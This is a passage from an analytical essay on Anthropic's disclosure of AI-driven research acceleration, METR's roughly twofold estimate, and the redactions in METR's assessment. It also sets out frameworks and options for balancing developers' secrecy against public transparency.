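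In Anthropic's defence, its public statement matched its central estimate, and it suspected that the true figure was lower. But the statement left out the uncertainty, which readers needed most. Publishing "just below two, and possibly above" seems unlikely to have given away a secret. Knowing the figure might have led competitors to invest more in AI assistance, but Anthropic had already told them that the speed-up was significant.

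The correction also took twelve weeks. Anthropic published its report on August 14, and METR published its review on November 5. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models improved as much in those twelve weeks as they once would have in 24. Delays in disclosure therefore do more harm as research accelerates.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Alongside its review, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's main benchmark evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

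| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of index scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% range covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well. A developer that published only one of these analyses could therefore have used a respectable method and reported either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

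METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach METR's conclusion from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public data also fit a different account, in which Anthropic's models improved at the old rate except for a single jump with Mythos. Scores from unreleased models make that account hard to defend.

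METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but other causes were harder to separate. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

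The November estimate doesn't show that the August statement was false, for two reasons. First, progress can be twice as fast as before without AI having doubled it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Second, METR's estimate describes October, whereas the August report covered models up to July. Anthropic's own private text provides a better criticism of the August statement.

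### What METR could not publish

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping competitors advance faster. Mowshowitz reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. METR found no such bottleneck, so the public can read its conclusion about how much AI progress might speed up, but not the analysis behind it.

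METR opened the assessment with a statement about the redactions, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted in the text where other redactions mattered. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, and it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

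This matters more when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. Much of METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its scientific judgement as well as its honesty. Even the METR team did not agree unanimously on the main estimate, and other competent researchers might have settled on 1.5 from the same data.

### Four tests for a redaction

METR has a method for judging redactions, which it used in its 2025 pilot review and again in March 2026 for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It applies four tests:

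- **Scope:** what kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons the developer gave publicly?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** does the missing text bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

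METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as "public safety". METR accepted the four intellectual property labels, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. For the fifth, METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

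The tests give different results for other kinds of text. The table shows the results for two examples. The first is an invented biological risk report in which a developer hides the names of two laboratory steps that its model explained well. The second is the research data missing from METR's November assessment.

| Test | Two laboratory steps (invented) | Anthropic's research data |
|---|---|---|
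| Scope | Two short passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Justification | The names could help someone make a weapon | The data could help other developers advance faster |
| Balance | Most readers lose little if the developer still describes how much the model helped | Readers cannot check a finding of great public importance |
| Materiality | High, if the developer argues that the remaining steps are too hard for a novice | High, because METR's conclusions depend on the data |

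A developer can easily justify withholding text that could enable misuse, but readers may still need that text to judge the developer's argument. For example, if the developer withholds the names of two steps in a process and those steps are the hardest, its whole argument could fail, and only someone who knows which steps they are can tell. The developer should keep the names secret and have a biologist with access to the full text confirm that the remaining steps are as difficult as it claims.

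Scope and balance are the harder tests to pass when a developer redacts commercially sensitive text. Almost everything about how a company trains its models has some value to competitors, so a developer could cite commercial sensitivity to remove nearly any passage. Publishing such text would also mainly harm the company, whereas publishing a recipe for a weapon endangers everyone. Developers should therefore normally be more willing to disclose commercial secrets than weapon recipes when they are material to a conclusion about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's November redactions are a harder case, because Anthropic says it removed information that could speed up its competitors, and faster AI development may itself be dangerous.

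### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators such as METR were not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions of interpretation.

Cotra expects publication to help AI companies first of all, because they need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it on their own systems. Without that knowledge they can't develop shared safety standards. Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from faster progress than company employees would, so they would probably favour standards that put more weight on safety. Readers could also judge the evaluators,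 making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could still interpret the incident about as well as she could. The November assessment doesn't give its readers enough information to do the same.

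Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the November redactions on similar grounds, according to Brinsa. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other developers could learn from the details how to go faster.

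Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, told Anthropic that this argument reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026). The redactions can't show who is right, because a company would remove much the same passages whether it feared a dangerous race or feared losing its lead.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, which is what worries Anthropic. Whether that learning is good depends on the evidence, because a competitor could use details of how Anthropic's monitors missed an incident to fix its own monitors, but could use findings about which parts of research AI speeds up most to develop AI faster. Cotra's case for publishing is therefore very strong for evidence about safeguards and misbehaviour, and developers have little excuse for withholding most of it. The case is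 weaker for evidence about acceleration, at least as far as competitors are concerned. Outside scientists would still be useful there, but they could examine the evidence privately.

### Options between publication and secrecy

The easiest option is a redaction summary, in which a reviewer states whether the missing material affected its conclusions. In its report on four companies, METR wrote that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore largely ignore the remaining redactions. In the November assessment, by contrast, the summary indicated that the published evidence was only part of METR's case. A redaction summary can't supply the missing evidence, but it helps readers decide how far to rely on the published text. It is much more useful coming from an outside reviewer than from the developer, who has an interest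 in calling its own redactions unimportant.

A developer can also give the full text to public officials in confidence, as signatories of the EU Code must do with their Model Reports. Byrne's committee is trying to get METR's full assessment this way. On December 4, White refused on Anthropic's behalf to hand over the redacted material, and Byrne replied the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

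Elected officials are accountable to the public in a way that private evaluators are not, and they can subpoena evidence without relying on a company's goodwill. Confidential filing would also address Anthropic's stated objection, provided that the officials kept the material secret. The main weakness is expertise, because when the evidence has several plausible interpretations, a committee may learn little from hundreds of pages of training data unless independent specialists analyse them. The committee could ask those specialists a narrow question, such as whether they would have reached METR's estimate from the same evidence.

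Trusted reviewers already have the expertise, and they can follow up an odd result with the people who produced it. The main drawback of using them is the added risk of theft. In one of its two security incidents, METR accidentally exposed part of its system, and attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through it (METR, 2026). Reviewers could show more of their reasoning without revealing secrets. For example, METR could publish each team member's estimate of the acceleration, so readers could see whether the dissenters estimated 1.8 or 1.2.

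Details of how a company trained a model lose much of their commercial value once competitors have moved on. A developer could therefore promise to publish the text it redacted for commercial reasons after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, unless an outside reviewer agreed that publishing it would still be dangerous. This would come too late to influence decisions about the models in question. But a developer that expected the text to be published eventually would have a reason to redact less, and reviewers would know that other scientists were going to check their interpretation.
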